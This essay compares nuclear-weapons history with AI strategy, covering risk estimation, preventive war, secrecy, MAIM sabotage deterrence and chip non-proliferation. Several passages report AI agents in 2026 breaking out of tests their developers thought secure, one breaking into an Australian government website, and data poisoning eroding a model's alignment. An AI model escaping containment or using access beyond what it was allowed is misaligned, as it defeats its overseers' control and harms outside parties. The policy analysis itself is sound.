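Ord thinks they were too sure of themselves. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. They had assumed that one type of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as they expected. When experts can make such an error, a tiny calculated risk is not the whole risk:

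total risk = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *q*

Here *p* is the risk if the calculation is sound, *e* is the chance that it is flawed, and *q* is the risk if it is flawed. Suppose experts calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

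This reasoning applies equally to a developer's claim that it can control its next model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic learned in 2026 that their agents had broken out of tests the companies thought were secure. Ord suggests the bomb scientists should have had a second team check the problem independently and a "red team" argue against going ahead. AI developers could do both, preferably with people from outside the company.

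But a warhead has no aims. If three independent locks each fail in one accident out of 100, all three fail in one out of a million, and a falling bomb does nothing to make that more likely. An AI agent pursues a goal and can try one route after another. If the attempts are independent, a barrier that stops 99 per cent of them will probably have failed by the 69th. Nuclear safety therefore gives good reasons to use several barriers and outside review, but engineers cannot assume that the barriers will be as reliable against an agent as against a crash.

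The danger to the owner also gives rivals a reason to share safety methods. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to do this with Moscow and Beijing. For complex nuclear technologies, sharing required close technical work and much trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. AI developers could exchange general testing methods fairly easily, but help with a particular model might reveal how it works.

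### Using a lead while it lasts

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was bound to end, and some Americans wanted to use it before it did. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

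The argument continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

If a later war would do ten times as much harm as a war now, attacking now looks worthwhile to anyone who puts the chance of the later war above 10 per cent. Supporters of preventive war thought the chance was far higher. The later war never came, though that does not prove they were wrong about the odds.

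Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950. They thought many Americans would find it repugnant, and they doubted that it would work. A committee of officers had estimated in 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe. The United States was therefore restrained partly by the weakness of its early arsenal. An AI system that could disarm a rival would remove that restraint.

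Some AI strategists already propose to turn a lead into lasting dominance. According to Transformer, a 2024 essay by Amodei describes an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share the economic benefits or face a superior military equipped with AI. This is much milder than Groves's proposal, but the Chinese government could still see it as an ultimatum with a deadline.

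Katzke and Futerman expect a follower to have a strong reason to attack first to escape such an ultimatum. Nuclear history offers little support for this, because in most of the attacks the country that was ahead struck the one that was behind. Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Daalder describes the 2026 war against Iran as an attempt to prevent an Iranian bomb. No country attacked the United States in the 1940s to stop its arsenal from growing. Sabotage might be easier for a follower in AI than an attack on Oak Ridge would have been for the Soviet Union, but that argument rests on the technology and has no nuclear precedent.

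The debate of the 1940s suggests that the side that is ahead should reassure its rivals about how it will use its lead. It is weaker evidence that a lead of a few months in AI would tempt anyone to start a war, because the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

### Early warning and secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine". Ord concludes that confident dismissals by prominent experts are weaker evidence than they seem. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. Grace found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

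Leo Szilard had more success with secrecy after the discovery of fission, when he persuaded several physicists to hold back sensitive results. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and in April 1939 published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's findings, the publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

The case of graphite shows how hard it is to judge whether the secrecy worked. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's secrecy appears to have helped, though Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace concludes that Szilard's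 efforts probably slowed the German programme, but may have made little difference because the programme was far behind for other reasons.

Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. After the war, they compared two editions of an official American report and found that the second left out a sentence about reactor poisoning, which had shut down the first Hanford reactor. The deletion alerted them to the problem's importance.

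*Lock Down the Labs*, in *Situational Awareness*, uses the physicists' arguments of 1939 to support much tighter security at AI companies. Teller wanted to keep fission results from the Nazis, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Ord draws a different lesson from the spying that followed. He expects key AI ideas to leak within about two months to two years, even with security as good as at Los Alamos. A developer that left safety work until just before it built AGI would therefore have little time to do it before rivals caught up. Secrecy may still be worth having for the months it gains, but developers would still need to do safety research early.

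### Builders who warn against their own work

In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. It predicted that an arms race would begin at once and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union did so in four.

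On 17 July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had refused them. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman. Groves fired many of the signers.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the atomic scientists failed to influence policy. The report's strongest claim is that people can reliably affect a decision only if they make it themselves. Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts that anyone who wants influence must understand the institutions involved. The scientists had little chance to learn how those institutions worked, because Roosevelt had deliberately kept them out of policy. Ord considers that a serious mistake,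 since the scientists had done much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences.

The AI industry's closest equivalent is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

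These signatories had much more power than the people who signed Szilard's petition. Amodei could slow down his own company, whereas none of the petitioners could stop a bombing. But Szilard needed to persuade only Truman, and nobody in 2026 could slow every developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, which helps explain why the statement did not ask any of them to pause. A sceptic could add that the statement's signatories asked for less than Szilard did and risked less by signing, since their employers agreed with them.

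People who build a dangerous technology often understand it before governments do, which is a good reason to bring them into policy early and to protect those who speak out. That doesn't mean governments should adopt whatever remedy they propose. Szilard was right about the chain reaction and the arms race, but he also helped start the American bomb programme because he feared a German one.

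## Deterrence: from mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

During the Cold War, each superpower deterred nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after this arrangement, mutual assured destruction, but relies on the threat of sabotage. A state that feared a rival's AI project would sabotage it before the rival could finish. This is more like bombing a reactor than like a nuclear standoff, and most of the conditions that kept the superpowers from using their arsenals are weaker for AI.

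### What made nuclear deterrence work

Retaliation deters an attacker who thinks it is likely and could not bear the result. Four conditions made nuclear retaliation seem likely and its result unbearable, though none held perfectly.

| Condition | What met it | Where it was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation survives the attack | Submarines at sea, missiles in hardened silos | Small or new arsenals, such as China's in the 1960s |
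| The act is easy to recognise | A launch or an explosion | False alarms |
| The victim knows who did it | Satellites and radars that track missiles | Smuggled bombs |
| No defence can avert the harm | Too many warheads, arriving too fast | Small arsenals facing missile defences |

Wildeford and Delaney give a similar list in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and add two conditions: that warheads are inert, so their owner is unlikely to lose control of them, and that each side understood the other could strike back.

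A defence that stopped 90 per cent of 400 warheads would still let 40 through. The superpowers nevertheless limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, because they worried that a state that trusted its defences might be tempted to attack first.

Nuclear deterrence did not prevent every attack on a nuclear-armed state. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. A nuclear threat is most believable when the survival of the state making it is at stake.

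### What MAIM proposes

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They focus mainly on superintelligence. They argue that a state that alone had it could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back and would also fear that it might lose control of the system, so they would try to stop the project early.

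MAIM aims to deter a bid for sole dominance, and leaves most AI research alone. The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies watch the rival's project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for instance by tampering with the training data.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre itself.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the reasons in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands also need little excuse to prepare such attacks, since that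 is their job.

These are good reasons to think that states *could* sabotage a project, but they do not show that fear of sabotage restrains anyone. Companies that expected an attack would be unlikely to concentrate hundreds of billions of dollars in large, exposed sites. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three made the weaker claim that MAIM would "become the default regime" as countries recognised the danger.

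The proposal also includes steps to make the standoff safer. Governments would discuss which projects they found intolerable, agree on the order of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let each other verify how the machines were being used. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival suspected them of preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years to build a better verification system.

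The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, for an international moratorium whose members should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". That airstrike would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM in its simplest form needs none, so each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

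### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence let both superpowers keep their weapons and threatened retaliation only if they were used, whereas MAIM would stop rivals from acquiring AGI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They call MAIM a form of preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually reserve "preemptive" for a strike meant to stop an imminent attack, and call a strike against a future capability "preventive". By that usage, an attack on a data centre that is still training a model is preventive.

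Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an American attack. China's early nuclear program is a better precedent for the United States and China. American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China had a few bombs. Neither government attacked.

The change from retaliation to prevention also alters what the deterred state stands to lose. Let *G* be what it would gain by succeeding, *D* the damage it would suffer if the threat were carried out, and *s* the chance of that happening. Going ahead is a bad bet if:

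*s* × *D* > (1 − *s*) × *G*, or *s* > *G* / (*G* + *D*)

| | Gain from success | Damage from the response | Chance of the response needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a province from a nuclear state | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Racing to superintelligence under MAIM | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The damage in the bottom row is small because sabotage mainly takes away the project, which the state would also lose by stopping. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made this objection in an earlier critique. Raising the damage to 1,000 would lower the required chance to 50 per cent, but the saboteur would then have to threaten something much closer to war.

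Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If it refused all talks while fortifying its data centres, its rivals would know what it intended.

The last of these signals is less clear than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest. A developer that protects its model weights well enough to keep out foreign spies would look much the same from outside whether it feared theft or planned to dominate the world. They themselves want to keep weights from terrorists. A developer could in principle keep out criminals but not state spies, but it is hard to imagine a government asking its companies for only that much security.

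### Choosing a red line

AI capability has mostly grown gradually, so a rival must decide how much progress to tolerate before acting. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to slicing a salami, because each step may be too small to fight over.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line. They propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. This is a sensible choice because such a project might turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. But progress toward it is also gradual. If people do half of a laboratory's research one year, a tenth the next and a hundredth the year after, the last stage may be almost as dangerous as full autonomy, yet satellite images would not distinguish it from the earlier stages.

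They also argue that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke that response. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably".

A vague line works well when ordinary behaviour stays far from it. China can easily avoid blacking out the American power grid, but AI companies move closer to a recursion through their ordinary work, as they give more of their research to their models. Courts can also work with vague rules because a judge settles disputes afterwards, whereas the United States and China would have no judge. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless hope that continuing talks and early acts of minor sabotage would clarify each side's limits.

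### Seeing it in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China can't monitor each other's AI projects well enough for the threat of sabotage to be a reliable deterrent. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a new algorithm may matter more, and DeepSeek's model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts. China would have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several of them at many sites, while the Chinese government can watch its developers' staff closely for foreign spies. A state that feared sabotage could also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

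Spying can make matters worse, because a spy who gets close enough to measure a rival's progress can also steal the method. The rival would have trouble telling whether the spy had come to measure or to steal.

A rival also has little time to act. Suppose a recursion would take six months to produce a superintelligence. If spies need three months to notice it and leaders need one to decide, two months remain for the sabotage. If the recursion takes three weeks, as some critics of MAIM fear, the rival learns of it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the recursion taking months to years. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its own agents had broken into an Australian government website, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

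### Whether the damage lasts

Destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if its owner has saved a copy of the weights elsewhere. Developers regularly save their progress during training, so they might lose only a few hours of work in an attack, and the loss of the chips would be more serious.

By the earlier estimate for chip controls, a country that lost nine-tenths of its computing power would regain its old position in about ten months if its chip supply kept growing quickly, or in about 25 months if it could get no more chips. Either delay would help a state that is close behind, but the attacker would have to strike again to keep the project from recovering.

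Nuclear history supports this. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Stuxnet probably wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and was at war with Iran again eight months later.

Wildeford and Delaney expect states to make AI projects harder to hit by spreading training among many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think the cost would slow the project. This is probably true as long as frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly.

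Stealing a rival's AI system might achieve more than destroying it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defends MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model weights counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft is also far less risky than a missile strike. But it gives a second state the dangerous system, so it does not reduce the risk that someone will lose control of it.

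Tampering with a project could make that danger worse. The Modern War Institute, writing about AI in nuclear command systems, warns that a flood of corrupted data could erode the features that keep an advanced system aligned with its owner's aims. Poisoning a rival's training data could have a similar effect, and the rival might not notice before using the model.

### Who did it, and what else they would hit

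Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on identifying the attacker. A ruined training run stops the project no matter who ruined it, and a developer that expects sabotage may hold back without knowing which country would carry it out.

That argument is right about stopping a project but less convincing about changing the rival's behaviour, because the rival must at least realise that somebody attacked it. Large training runs often fail on their own. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. A rival could mistake covert sabotage for another fault, and then the sabotage would not deter it. A nervous government could also mistake a real fault for an attack and blame an innocent country.

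An open attack would send a clearer message but do more harm to bystanders. Civilian businesses don't depend on missile silos, whereas a large data centre may serve banks and hospitals in dozens of countries, possibly including the attacker's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services, but the same machines can serve customers and do research. An attack on the chip supply would spread the damage further, because factories in Taiwan make chips for much of the world's electronics industry, including China's.

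According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed the largest data centres are. Both claims may be true, because stopping one company's training run is much easier than crippling a country's AI industry.

The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than an American lead. The Modern War Institute says Washington has not made clear whether its nuclear protection covers private AI companies, and suggests declaring some laboratories off limits. If China believed such a declaration, MAIM would no longer restrain those laboratories.

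### When a strike looks worthwhile

A government that suspects a rival's project has to weigh two disasters. Let *p* be the probability that the project will give the rival dominance, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *W* the expected cost of the war that an attack might start. If an attack would certainly stop the project, it is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *L* > *W*

Suppose domination would do 1,000 units of harm and a nuclear war 2,000. If a covert cyberattack has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, *W* is 100, and the government should attack once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. If a missile strike has a 20 per cent chance, *W* is 400 and *p* must exceed 40 per cent. If the attacks work only half the time, these thresholds double to 20 and 80 per cent.

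The government does not know *p*, so it relies on intelligence. Suppose five of 100 large AI projects would lead to dominance. Analysts raise the alarm about four of those five, but also about some of the 95 harmless ones.

| Share of harmless projects that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right | Cyberattack (needs 10%) | Missile strike (needs 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | Attack | Wait |
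| 10% | 30% | Attack | Wait |
| 1% | 81% | Attack | Attack |

In the middle row, a government willing to use cyberattacks would hit four of the five dangerous projects, missing the one that raised no alarm, along with nine or ten harmless ones. A government that had only missiles would wait, and all five dangerous projects would go ahead. Both governments would be following the rule correctly under the same uncertainty.

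The needless attacks would still be rational. On these figures, 13 or 14 cyberattacks and one missed project have an expected loss of about 2,350, compared with 5,000 for never attacking. This result depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, which nobody could calculate with any confidence.

Waiting for better information is also risky. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think that a state could block an attack if it reached superintelligence first, so a rival would feel pressure to act early. Each side would also know that the other felt this pressure. The researchers fear that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

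Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that poor information would tempt states to attack even if no one had heard of MAIM. They add that talks and verification would reduce the errors. In the table, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would spare about nine harmless projects, so verification is worth having.

Whether threats of sabotage would lead to verification is still disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that suspicious states would accept inspectors without pressure. But a state that expects an attack also has a reason to hide its data centres, since the attacker could use an inspector's report to target them.

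### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM prepares for a sudden leap that probably won't come. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to need years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and keep up in the technology. Above all, each would protect its society and data centres so well that no attacker could expect to disable them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it.

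Mazarr would disperse and conceal AI equipment for the sake of stability, while Hendrycks and Khoja want it to stay exposed for the same reason. Mazarr's approach is closer to Cold War practice, in which hardened silos and hidden submarines made a first strike pointless. But a hardened data centre protects any bid for dominance under way inside it as well as the owner's ability to retaliate, which was all that a hardened silo protected.

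Whether states should rely on resilience or a standing threat of sabotage depends mostly on how fast AI advances. If progress stays gradual, resilience is much safer. If AI that improves itself could give one state an overwhelming lead in a few months, a rival might not trust its defences to hold and would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.

### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear state

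Both sides in this debate have to consider how AGI would affect nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls this the most important strategic question about AGI. The paper discusses a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

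It is uncertain whether AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal, and there are several obstacles. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and missiles can work with technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. American warheads are not on a network that a hacker could reach. Submarines can stay hundreds of feet down for long periods, and physics limits how much engine noise travels through a churning sea, however good the detection software is. The systems that carry launch orders look more vulnerable to hackers than the weapons do.

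An attacker would also have to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker can sink each with probability *q*. If the attempts are independent, the attacker sinks all eight with probability *q*⁸, which is 43 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent and 92 per cent if *q* is 99 per cent. Even when *q* is 99 per cent, there is an 8 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single American submarine carries about 90 warheads.

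But the attempts may not be independent, because a sensor that reliably found one submarine would probably find the others. The Modern War Institute says sensors might detect submarines by their wakes or by faint changes in water temperature. It also reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using swarms of underwater drones to follow American submarines through narrow straits. AI can also help submarines hide, for instance by running decoy drones that sound like them. The institute expects the advantage to shift back and forth, with neither side sure who is ahead. That uncertainty could encourage an arms race, or it could make a first strike look too risky.

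A nuclear state's fear of being disarmed could be dangerous even if its weapons were secure from attack. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear states to consider giving more officers the power to launch, in case drones killed the president. Some might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic Soviet system of this kind, and North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A weak state could threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each of these measures would make a disarming attack less attractive but an accidental or unauthorised war more likely.

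If nuclear deterrence holds, AGI could still change what happens outside the nuclear powers' borders. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten to risk its own cities over Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib think a state with AGI might win such wars far more often, and start more of them. If the United States lost the AGI race, it might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

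That would weaken the case for sabotage. If the loser of the race would lose influence abroad but keep its independence, the loss in the strike calculation might be 200 instead of 1,000. A cyberattack would then be worthwhile only if the chance that the rival was about to achieve dominance were at least 50 per cent, up from 10 per cent. A missile strike would never be worthwhile, because its expected cost of 400 exceeds the loss it would prevent. MAIM therefore makes most sense if AGI can defeat nuclear deterrence, although a saboteur would have to act before that happened, while its victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

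## Non-proliferation, inspection and international ownership

Supporters of sabotage threats hope to replace them eventually with an agreement that each side can check. Nuclear history offers several models. Most countries renounced the bomb in return for help with nuclear power, the superpowers inspected each other's missiles, and in 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own every dangerous nuclear plant. All of these require something officials can count and governments that want an agreement enough to accept its burdens. Large AI projects contain plenty that officials could count, but governments willing to accept those burdens are harder to find.

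### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty affirms those other members' right to civilian nuclear technology, which members promise to share. The five also agree to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

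The practice of offering countries civilian nuclear help in return for restraint on weapons goes back to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in 1953. That help could also bring a country closer to a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would not sell.

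At first, inspectors checked only the material a state had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its main research centre while a secret weapons programme used other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 war exposed this, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. States can decline it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

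### How much the treaty achieved

In *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian, Chris LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that admirers of the treaty credit it with results that had other causes.

| What decided the outcome, according to the essay | Countries |
|---|---|
| American pressure, backed by security guarantees, trade and threats to end military support | South Korea, Taiwan |
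| Long American and British pressure | Libya |
| Israeli air strikes | Iraq, Syria |
| The cost of a bomb programme | Sweden, Switzerland |
| Democratic change and a turn to regional cooperation | Argentina, Brazil |
| The end of apartheid and new priorities | South Africa |
| Determination to build the bomb despite outside pressure | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |

Some of these entries are too simple. Israel's 1981 strike, for example, did not end Iraq's programme. American pressure on South Korea also worked partly through the treaty, which Seoul ratified in 1975 while under that pressure. A 2016 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater willingness of countries with little interest in the bomb to join.

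LaRoche and Panda's argument about determined states is stronger. A treaty that governments can refuse or leave will not stop a government that accepts the consequences. Even China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

If states gave up their nuclear weapons programmes in large part because of outside pressure, the precedent is less useful for AI. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, so they had a lot to lose by defying it. The United States has no such leverage over China, the country whose AI worries it most.

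### Rationing chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI in which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. In a 2025 paper, Belfield calls this a Secure Chips Agreement and proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, asks the United States and its allies to commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping outsiders from undercutting these efforts, partly through export controls.

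Belfield's proposal is less restrictive than the NPT, because a certified country could train frontier models as long as it regulated them properly. This avoids a permanent division between countries that may have the technology and countries that may not. But the United States itself might not qualify for certification, since its main federal commitment on frontier AI is an accord that no court can enforce. Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five nuclear-armed states recognized by the NPT have not kept their promise to disarm, and a chip agreement that exempted the United States, its leading member, would invite the same complaint.

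The reward is also easier to put to dangerous use than it was with nuclear power. Reactor fuel needs months of further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, whereas chips used to run a commercial model can be switched to training a dangerous one within a day. Certifying a country's laws would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to check how it used the chips after delivery.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the whole approach in their AI Frontiers essay. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They consider the present dominance of a few chip companies temporary, and point out that export controls give excluded countries a reason to develop substitutes. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments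 will also have less need for restricted chips.

A simple calculation shows how substitutes weaken the bargain. Suppose the club's chips are worth 100 units a year to a country, and the chips and models it could get elsewhere are worth *S*. It will accept the club's rules only if:

cost of the rules < 100 − *S*

Suppose a country values what the club offers at 100 and the available substitutes at 20. The club can then impose rules that the country considers a burden of almost 80. If the substitutes improve to 80, that limit falls to less than 20. Better Chinese chips and open models would therefore reduce what the club can demand well before they removed the country's reason to join.

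Governments can still withhold the chips needed for frontier training, so Horowitz and Kahn overstate their case when they say that AI has no input a government can withhold. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for technologies that are already widespread. But aviation relies on exclusion too, since the United States does not let airlines open new routes to it if their home country's aviation authority falls short of ICAO standards. Belfield's chip rule is quite similar, so the two camps disagree less about the method than about how long chips will stay scarce enough for withholding them to work as a penalty.

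The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes rival clubs that are already forming. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 26 signatories, aims to secure the AI supply chain and reduce dependence on China. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown to 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Kazakhstan belongs to both. China is also the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, so it too could withhold supplies.

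The NPT had more favourable politics than a chip agreement would. Washington and Moscow were rivals, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they drafted much of the treaty together. Moscow was most concerned about West Germany. A chip agreement that excluded China would leave out the country best able to supply substitute chips.

### Inspecting a rival

Several prominent people want an IAEA for AI. They include António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that such proposals often confuse two different jobs. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian industry is really civilian. Arms-control inspectors check whether rivals are keeping their promises to each other, and the method depends on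 the promise. Monitoring a test ban can be entirely remote, while the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed very intrusive inspections.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one in the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for 13 years, measuring and sometimes X-raying what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans only had to check that no SS-20s were leaving Votkinsk, and they could do that without knowing how the permitted missile worked.

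An AI treaty would need an equally narrow question, which is hard to write. If it banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ and later use another 9 × 10²⁵ to "improve" it. The treaty would have to specify whether to add these together, and whether to count the computing power that another model used to write the training examples. Panda and McKeon call such definitions annoying but critical.

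Inspections do not need to detect every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms agreements for Ronald Reagan, thought verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. The IAEA similarly aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn the plutonium into a bomb, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium.

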